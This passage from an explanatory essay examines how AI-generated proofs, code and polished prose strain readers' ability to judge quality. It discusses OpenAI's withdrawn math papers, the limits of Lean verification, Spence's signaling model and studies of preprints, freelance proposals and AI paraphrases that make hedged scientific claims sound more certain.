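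The Unique Games proof was part of a larger release. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts covering 372 groups of results, after giving an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. OpenAI withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, Retraction Watch reported that month. The error invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two related papers, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. OpenAI also revised 14 others, correcting proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations.

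The 17 withdrawn or revised papers make up 2.4% of the release, but this early count covers only the problems found so far, and the true number may be much higher. About 42% of the main results came with proof code that a computer can check, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the unchecked proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

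Many of these papers make a worse impression than their mathematics warrants, the reverse of a polished false proof. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI garbage and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him, Infobae reports. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) quotes another mathematician who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin". Not everyone had a bad impression. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile noted that the papers he looked at cited other authors better.

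Deleting a baffling proof from a stranger used to be a sensible way to save time, because few such proofs were right. If Sutherland is correct about this release, doing so now would mean discarding many true theorems. But reading every proof is hardly practical. Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his own field, and found seven relevant, and only one had a formal check, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

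### What a proof checker guarantees

A proof checker lets mathematicians accept a proof without relying on how convincing it looks. The best known is Lean, a programming language in which people or AI models write both a theorem and its proof. A small part of the software, the kernel, tests whether each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results, and the proof's style does not affect the result.

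In Lean, the false proof about multiples of 12 would fail at the step that begins with "Likewise". The rule used to conclude that 3 divides n requires a proof that 3 is prime. Using the same rule for 4 would require a proof that 4 is prime, and Lean's kernel would reject any attempt.

Long before chatbots, mathematicians wanted computers to check proofs. Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, combined hundreds of pages of reasoning with extensive computer calculations. After years of review, the journal's referees could not certify the proof, and Hales looked for a way to have a computer check it, according to The Indian Express's *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*.

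The proof of the Riemann hypothesis consists of roughly 17 million lines of Lean, which nobody could read. The non-profit organisation that develops Lean ran the code through its checker and declared "full confidence" in the proof the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. Lean has had bugs, but programmers have written versions of its kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another.

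Checking a proof also takes less effort than it used to. Klowden and Tao estimated that translating a proof into formal code took five to ten times as long as writing it. According to Mint, OpenAI said its model spent about 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes solution and 17 hours formalising and verifying it. The first figure compares translation with writing a proof and the second with finding one, which takes longer. Even so, they suggest that translation is no longer the main obstacle for a company with enough computing power.

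### Whether the theorem is the right one

Lean can certify that a formal statement follows from its definitions and axioms, but people still have to decide whether the statement matches what they meant. Suppose somebody formalised the example as "if n² is a multiple of 12, then n is a multiple of 6". This is true, and Lean would accept a correct proof of it. If the accompanying paper still gave the conclusion as "n is a multiple of 12", the paper would be wrong even though the proof passed the check.

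Klowden and Tao give a subtler example using Fermat's last theorem, which says that no natural numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. This assumes that the natural numbers start at 1. If the formal version allows zero, then 0³ + 1³ = 1³ is a counterexample, and an AI could produce a certified proof that the theorem is false. They also warn that someone could subtly alter a definition in a shared library of formal mathematics, which would change the meaning of every theorem that uses it.

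The Navier–Stokes result shows how a check can mislead readers even when the theorem is right. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his team found that the Lean code doesn't match the proof in the written paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code contains a correct solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, Lean has verified the proof in the code, but the written proof still needs an ordinary review. Readers who see that the paper comes with a Lean check could easily assume that the check covers the paper's argument.

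Mathematicians and physicists can also disagree about what a verified theorem achieves. OpenAI's computer-checked proof on Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind the strong nuclear force, establishes that a version of the theory exists. OpenAI presented this as part of a problem that carries a million-dollar prize. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a critical blog post, objects that the official problem description rules out this type of existence proof unless the solver also proves further properties. That objection would hold even if the code had no errors. A later post, *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, dismisses the expert committee's assessment as mostly a check that the code matches the claims in prose, but people have to do that check because Lean can't.

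Checking what a theorem states is usually far less work than checking its proof. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) argues that a reader needs to understand only the statement, the definitions and the assumptions. The Riemann hypothesis takes a sentence to state, but its proof takes 17 million lines. For a new and specialised theorem, the definitions may run to many pages, and a reader who skims them because the code passed is again trusting appearances.

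### Programs that look right

Programmers, unlike readers of proofs, can run the code, but they don't always do so before judging an answer. In an early study of ChatGPT, *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2024), Kabir and colleagues examined its answers to 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help one another. They found incorrect information in 52% of the answers and called 77% of them verbose. In a test, 12 programmers overlooked the misinformation 39% of the time. They preferred ChatGPT's answers to human ones 35% of the time, citing their thoroughness and articulate style.

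The model was far weaker than current ones, so the 52% figure is now only of historical interest. The programmers preferred the human answers in most cases and noticed more errors than they missed. The study didn't present the same mistakes in terse answers, so it can't show how many the programmers would have caught if the writing had been less polished.

A small function shows how code and its description can be wrong together:

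```python
def is_leap_year(year):
    """Return True if the year is a leap year."""
    # Years divisible by 4 are leap years, except century years.
    return year % 4 == 0 and year % 100 != 0
```

A leap-year function can have a clear name, a helpful comment and code that does exactly what the comment describes, and still be wrong. If the comment and code exclude every century year, the function gives the wrong answer for 2000, because century years divisible by 400 are leap years. A reviewer who compared the code with the comment would find no conflict, just as a reader can find no contradiction in an explanation based on false premises.

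A test runs the function on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Tests for 1900, 2023 and 2024 would all pass. Ten years picked at random from 1901 to 2099 would include 2000 only about 5% of the time. If the model that wrote the function also wrote the tests, it might include a test for 2000 with the wrong expected result, which the function would pass. Good tests can replace a programmer's impression of how the code behaves on the inputs they cover, as long as the expected results come from a reliable source such as a published calendar. They don't show how the code behaves on other inputs, or whether another programmer will be able to maintain it.

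Formal verification can cover every input at once. Leonardo de Moura originally developed Lean to certify that software is free of bugs, and people still use it for that. But a programmer who copied the rule from the leap-year function's comment into the specification could prove that the function meets it for every year, including 2000. As a reader commented on *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026), verification shows that a program does what somebody wrote down, but not that they wrote down the right thing.

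In the slides *Lean*, de Moura describes asking Claude to prove a theorem called append_length, which Lean then checked. The theorem states that when a function joins two lists, the result is as long as the two originals together. This guarantee is useful and holds for lists of any length, but a faulty function that put the second list before the first would also satisfy it.

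## Scientific papers and the falling cost of good prose

With a proof checker, readers don't have to rely on their impression of a proof, but no program can confirm from a paper's text that a chemist made the measurements it reports. Editors and referees have to judge most research from the written account, often in a hurry, and many treat careful prose as a sign of careful work. The economist Michael Spence devised a model that explains when readers can trust such a sign and what happens when it becomes easy to produce.

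### Spence's model

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) considers employers who can see an applicant's education but not their ability. If education takes able people less effort, they may be the only ones who find it worth getting, and employers can then infer ability from it.

The same reasoning applies to prose. Suppose polished writing earns an author a reward R, such as a better chance of publication. Only able authors will supply it if:

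cost to able authors < R < cost to weaker authors

Suppose the reward for polishing a paper is worth 10 hours of work, and polishing takes able authors 6 hours and weaker authors 15. Only able authors polish their papers, because they gain the equivalent of 4 hours, while weaker authors would lose 5. Suppose also that each group writes 50 papers, and that 80% of the able authors' papers are sound, compared with 30% of the weaker authors'. Then 80% of polished papers are sound, compared with 55% of all papers. Polish has high cue validity here because it appears on 73% of sound papers and 22% of unsound ones, a likelihood ratio of about 3.3.

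If AI cuts the two polishing times to 1 hour and 2 hours, both groups polish every paper. A polished paper is then as likely to be sound as the average paper (55%), so the likelihood ratio is 1.

The reward would shrink as readers caught on, but authors might still have to polish. Suppose the 10-hour reward reflected the 50-point gap in soundness between polished and unpolished papers. If readers still assumed that any unpolished paper came from a weaker author, the gap would fall to 25 points and the reward to about 5 hours. That is still more time than either group spends polishing, so everyone would keep doing it even though readers learned nothing from it.

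Losing the signal has some benefits. In lecture notes on Spence's paper, the economist David Autor notes that people can spend more on signals than the information is worth to society. In the example, the able authors used to spend a total of 300 hours on polish, and all 100 authors together now spend 150. The old signal was also unfair. An able researcher writing in a second language might have needed 12 hours to polish a sound paper, decided not to, and seen it dismissed as weak.

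Polished prose can still signal an author's ability when AI makes writing faster. If AI cut the time needed to 1 hour for able authors but only to 12 hours for weaker ones, perhaps because correcting an AI draft takes expertise, polish would stay as informative as before. In the podcast episode *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Bo Cowgill likewise argues that AI can make signals less informative or reveal skill more clearly, depending on the conditions.

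### Two million preprints

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, looked for this change in science. They collected 2.1 million preprints, which are papers that authors post online, usually before peer review. The preprints dated from January 2018 to June 2024 and came from the sites arXiv (mostly mathematics, physics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science, law and the humanities).

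To detect AI help, the researchers measured how often each word appeared in abstracts from before ChatGPT, then had GPT-3.5 rewrite those abstracts and measured again. They treated each later abstract as a mixture of the two kinds of text:

probability of a sentence = (1 − α) × its probability in human text + α × its probability in AI text

For each abstract, they estimated α, the share of sentences that AI wrote or changed, by choosing the value that best fitted the abstract's sentences. They counted a paper as AI-assisted if its α was above 0.1.

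They measured the complexity of the writing by reversing the Flesch score, a standard measure of reading ease:

complexity = 1.015 × words per sentence + 84.6 × syllables per word − 206.835

An abstract with 20 words per sentence and 1.8 syllables per word scores about −34 on the formula. Raising the syllables per word to 1.9 adds 8.5 points, as much as making every sentence eight words longer. Long words therefore raise the score most, and Oppenheimer's thesaurus-padded essays would have scored well. The formula is a doubtful measure of good prose, although Kusumegi and colleagues cite earlier work that linked complex writing to scientific merit.

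They measured quality by whether a journal or conference had published the paper by June 2024. Among papers posted since 2023 with no detected AI help, those with more complex writing were more likely to have been published. The reverse was true among AI-assisted papers, although their writing was more complex on average. The researchers found the same reversal in 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference, where they used referees' scores as the measure of quality.

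This compares two groups of papers from the same period, so it doesn't show how the relation changed after ChatGPT appeared. The result also differs from Spence's model, which predicts that polish should be unrelated to quality when it takes little effort. A negative relation might arise if researchers who left most of the writing to AI produced both the most complex prose and the weakest research. For a referee who can't tell which papers had AI help, the two relations would partly cancel out.

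Researchers also posted more papers after they started using AI, compared with similar researchers who showed no sign of using it.

| Site | Estimated rise in output | Extra papers per year | Average papers per author in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 36.2% | 0.83 | 2.38 |
| bioRxiv | 52.9% | 0.66 | 1.65 |
| SSRN | 59.8% | 0.55 | 1.83 |

The percentages and the counts of extra papers come from different statistical models, so they don't match exactly. Both suggest that the average adopter's output rose substantially, but by less than one paper a year.

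### What the preprints can't settle

The detector makes mistakes. On arXiv abstracts, its scores correlated at 0.64 with those of GPTZero, a commercial detector, but Kusumegi and colleagues found correlations of only 0.15 to 0.30 with a third method. Random mistakes would make the two groups of papers look more alike, so they are unlikely to have caused opposite relations in the two groups. Systematic mistakes are more worrying. The detector almost certainly misses authors who edit AI text heavily, so the AI-assisted group contains too many who left it unedited. The reversal may therefore apply more to careless use of AI than to its use in general.

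Publication is also a weak measure of quality. A paper posted in spring 2024 had only a few months to get through peer review, though the reversal remained after the researchers accounted for the month of posting. When they checked 50 SSRN papers they had counted as unpublished, they found that five had been published. A harder problem is that the referees who decide what gets published also read the prose. If they admire complex human writing and dislike text that sounds like ChatGPT, the same pattern could appear in both publication rates and referees' scores even if the research were equally good.

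The rise in output may be partly an artefact of how the researchers identified AI users. An author who posted nothing after 2022 could never be counted as an AI user, and a prolific author had more chances to be flagged. If the detector flagged a random 20% of papers, 67% of authors with five papers would be counted as AI users, but only 20% of those with one, even if AI had no effect on output. The researchers left out the month of adoption to reduce this problem, and they acknowledge that they can't establish cause.

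The differences between groups of authors are consistent with AI making it easier to write in a second language. Output rose by 43.0% to 89.3%, depending on the site, for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions. For authors with names classed as white at institutions in English-speaking countries, it rose by 23.7% to 46.2%. Software guessed the authors' backgrounds from their names with about 85% accuracy, so some authors are in the wrong group. If the pattern is right, the cue that referees lost had partly counted against good researchers for their English.

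### Job applications

Job applications allow a closer test of the model, because a hiring website can record how long applicants spend writing. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied 2.7 million applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers send employers a price and a short written proposal. They had a language model score a large share of the proposals from 0 to 18, mostly on how well they addressed the particular job. They measured effort as the time between opening the job post and applying, which averaged about a minute and a half before ChatGPT was released.

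In that period, proposals largely fit Spence's model. The same worker wrote a better-tailored proposal when they spent longer on it, and workers who spent longer were more likely to complete the job successfully if hired. Improving a proposal by one standard deviation raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as cutting their price by $26, when the average price was $149.

By spring 2024, the same improvement was worth about $15. Scores had also become more spread out, so the value of a single point fell further, from about $9.20 to $3.30. Among proposals written with the website's own AI tool, those that took longer to write scored lower. Better proposals no longer predicted that a hired worker would complete the job, yet employers still gave them some weight.

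Galdin and Silbert then simulated the earlier market with no written signals. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often, and average wages fell by 5%. The simulation removes the signal completely, so it probably overstates the effects so far.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same website around the launch of its AI tool in April 2023. Letters improved the most among workers whose earlier letters were the least tailored. The correlation between a tailored letter and a reply from the employer fell by 52%. Over the first five months, they found no change in overall hiring, wages or job completion. Workers wrote only 17% of letters with the tool, and these totals could stay the same even if different people got the jobs.

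*Labor market signals* (2026) reports that AI improved weaker applicants' cover letters the most but did not get them more interviews, because the improvements were mainly in standard passages that matter less to recruiters. When recruiters learned that applicants had used AI, they valued high-quality human-written letters more.

### Cautious claims made firmer

AI polishing can also change what a paper claims. Scientists write "may reduce" when the evidence is tentative, and a model asked to smooth the prose may change this to "reduces". *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. Five models rewrote 397 sentences reporting scientific findings, either as a paraphrase or in the style of *The New York Times*, and 800 sentences from radiology reports, either as a paraphrase or in simple language for a patient. One report gave a chronic lung disease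 as a possible explanation for an enlarged space behind the breastbone, and a model's paraphrase stated it as the cause.

The researchers used another model, GPT-5.4 mini, to judge which version of each sentence sounded more certain. To check its judgements, they had 129 people compare 240 pairs. The people agreed only weakly with one another, at about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The model's judgements matched the average human view better than a typical individual's did (a correlation of 0.47 against 0.34). The model is therefore a reasonable guide to overall tendencies, but not to whether a particular sentence changed.

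By this measure, the models changed the certainty of 38% to 64% of the scientific sentences they paraphrased, and up to 75% of those they turned into news. Most made claims firmer 1.5 to 2 times as often as they made them more cautious. The changes could also build up with repeated paraphrasing. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the radiology sentences firmer after one paraphrase, and 40% after paraphrasing its own output five times.

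Not every model is biased towards certainty. When the researchers tested larger models on rewriting news, Claude Opus 4.7 made 32% of claims firmer and 24% more cautious, while GPT-5.4 made 15% firmer and 31% more cautious. In the version of the test that used whole abstracts, firmer claims were 3 to 11 times as common as more cautious ones, but the researchers had not checked that version against human judgements.

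When told to preserve certainty, a model made claims stronger about as often as it made them weaker, but it still changed the certainty of about 40% of the sentences. An author who knows the evidence can put a lost "may" back, but researchers who use AI because they are less sure of their English may find such a change harder to notice.

### How experts rate AI-edited papers

In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, Miletić and Falk (2026) had 20 language technology researchers compare passages from papers with versions polished by GPT-3.5. On a scale where 0 is no preference and 2 is the strongest, they favoured the AI versions by 0.44 for clarity and 0.25 for excitement, but by only 0.08 for trustworthiness, which could be due to chance. The five interviewed afterwards were generally negative about AI writing, although the full group's ratings had favoured it.

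In *LLM or Human?* (2026), Akpinar, Avula and colleagues showed abstracts of papers from before ChatGPT to 69 people, most with a background in machine learning. Some abstracts were the originals, some were originals edited by a small Llama model, and some were written by the model from the rest of the paper. The researchers told about half of the participants which kind they were reading. The others guessed correctly 35 times out of 98, about what would be expected by chance. They recognised only three of the 33 abstracts written entirely by the model. The table shows average trust on a scale from −2 to 2.

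| Abstract | Trust, source disclosed | Trust, source not disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| AI-edited | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| AI-written | 0.54 | 0.51 |

Akpinar and colleagues conclude that readers rate AI-edited abstracts most favourably. Readers who knew the source did strongly prefer the edited version when shown all three. But readers who didn't know gave edited abstracts the lowest average trust and AI-written ones the highest, though these differences are small and could easily be due to chance. Readers may have liked the idea of a human author with AI help more than the resulting text.

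In both studies, polish made little difference to experts' trust. But neither compared sound research with weak research, so they can't show whether polish makes weak papers harder to spot.

### Reputation and displays of evidence

Readers who can't rely on prose to judge quality may rely more on the author's reputation. On Freelancer.com, Cui and colleagues found that the correlation between a worker's reputation score and getting a reply rose by 22% after the AI tool was introduced. Kusumegi and colleagues expect editors to rely more on authors' status and institutions, which would undo some of the benefit of AI for researchers who write in a second language.

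Reputation is harder to fake than prose, but newcomers have none, however good their work. It may also be a poor substitute for prose as a sign of quality. Galdin and Silbert estimated that, apart from the proposal, everything employers could see about a worker, including reputation, explained only about 3% of the variation in ability. That estimate comes from small coding jobs, and a scientist's publication record may be more informative.

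Another option is to show readers how much evidence supports a text. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a panel that shows how many of a text's claims have support, such as "5 / 5", and lists the sources. In the study, 81 people rated short summaries about silk, matcha tea and quantum computing from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). Some summaries were true, and others were fluent inventions, such as a history of silk under a fictional dynasty.

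| Shown with the text | Rating of fabricated text | Rating of true text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.28 | 5.78 | −0.50 |
| "AI-generated" banner | 5.04 | 6.70 | +1.66 |
| Evidence panel | 3.93 | 8.08 | +4.15 |

Without help, participants couldn't tell true summaries from invented ones. The panel made a large difference, but the researchers had set it by hand to always be right. The experiment shows that people will follow such a display, which helps only if the display is accurate. The topics also differed between conditions, which may explain part of the difference.

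The automatic version is much less reliable. It splits a text into claims, searches the web for each one, and gives every source a weight based on its reputation and how well it matches the claim. It also has the model answer the question five times and measures how often the answers contradict one another. The score is:

score = (1 − contradiction rate) × tanh(⅕ × Σ support^1.2)

Here "support" is the total weight of the sources for one claim, Σ sums over the claims, and tanh keeps the result below 1. On 200 AI answers, the score separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.535, where 0.5 is guessing. The web evidence alone scored 0.47, partly because many web pages also support popular misconceptions. The contradiction check alone did best, at 0.60.

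The formula also adds up support without dividing by the number of claims. A text with five claims, each backed by one perfect source, scores 0.76 if the answers never contradict one another. Adding fifteen unsupported claims leaves the score at 0.76, so an author could pad a paper with speculation without penalty.

Even a better formula would have trouble with research papers. The system gives the highest weight to government sites, universities, Wikipedia and major news outlets, so it partly measures reputation again. Zhang and colleagues warn that it favours established knowledge and could make new findings, or knowledge that isn't online, look false. A paper's references can support its background claims, but if its main result is new, no other source will have confirmed it yet.
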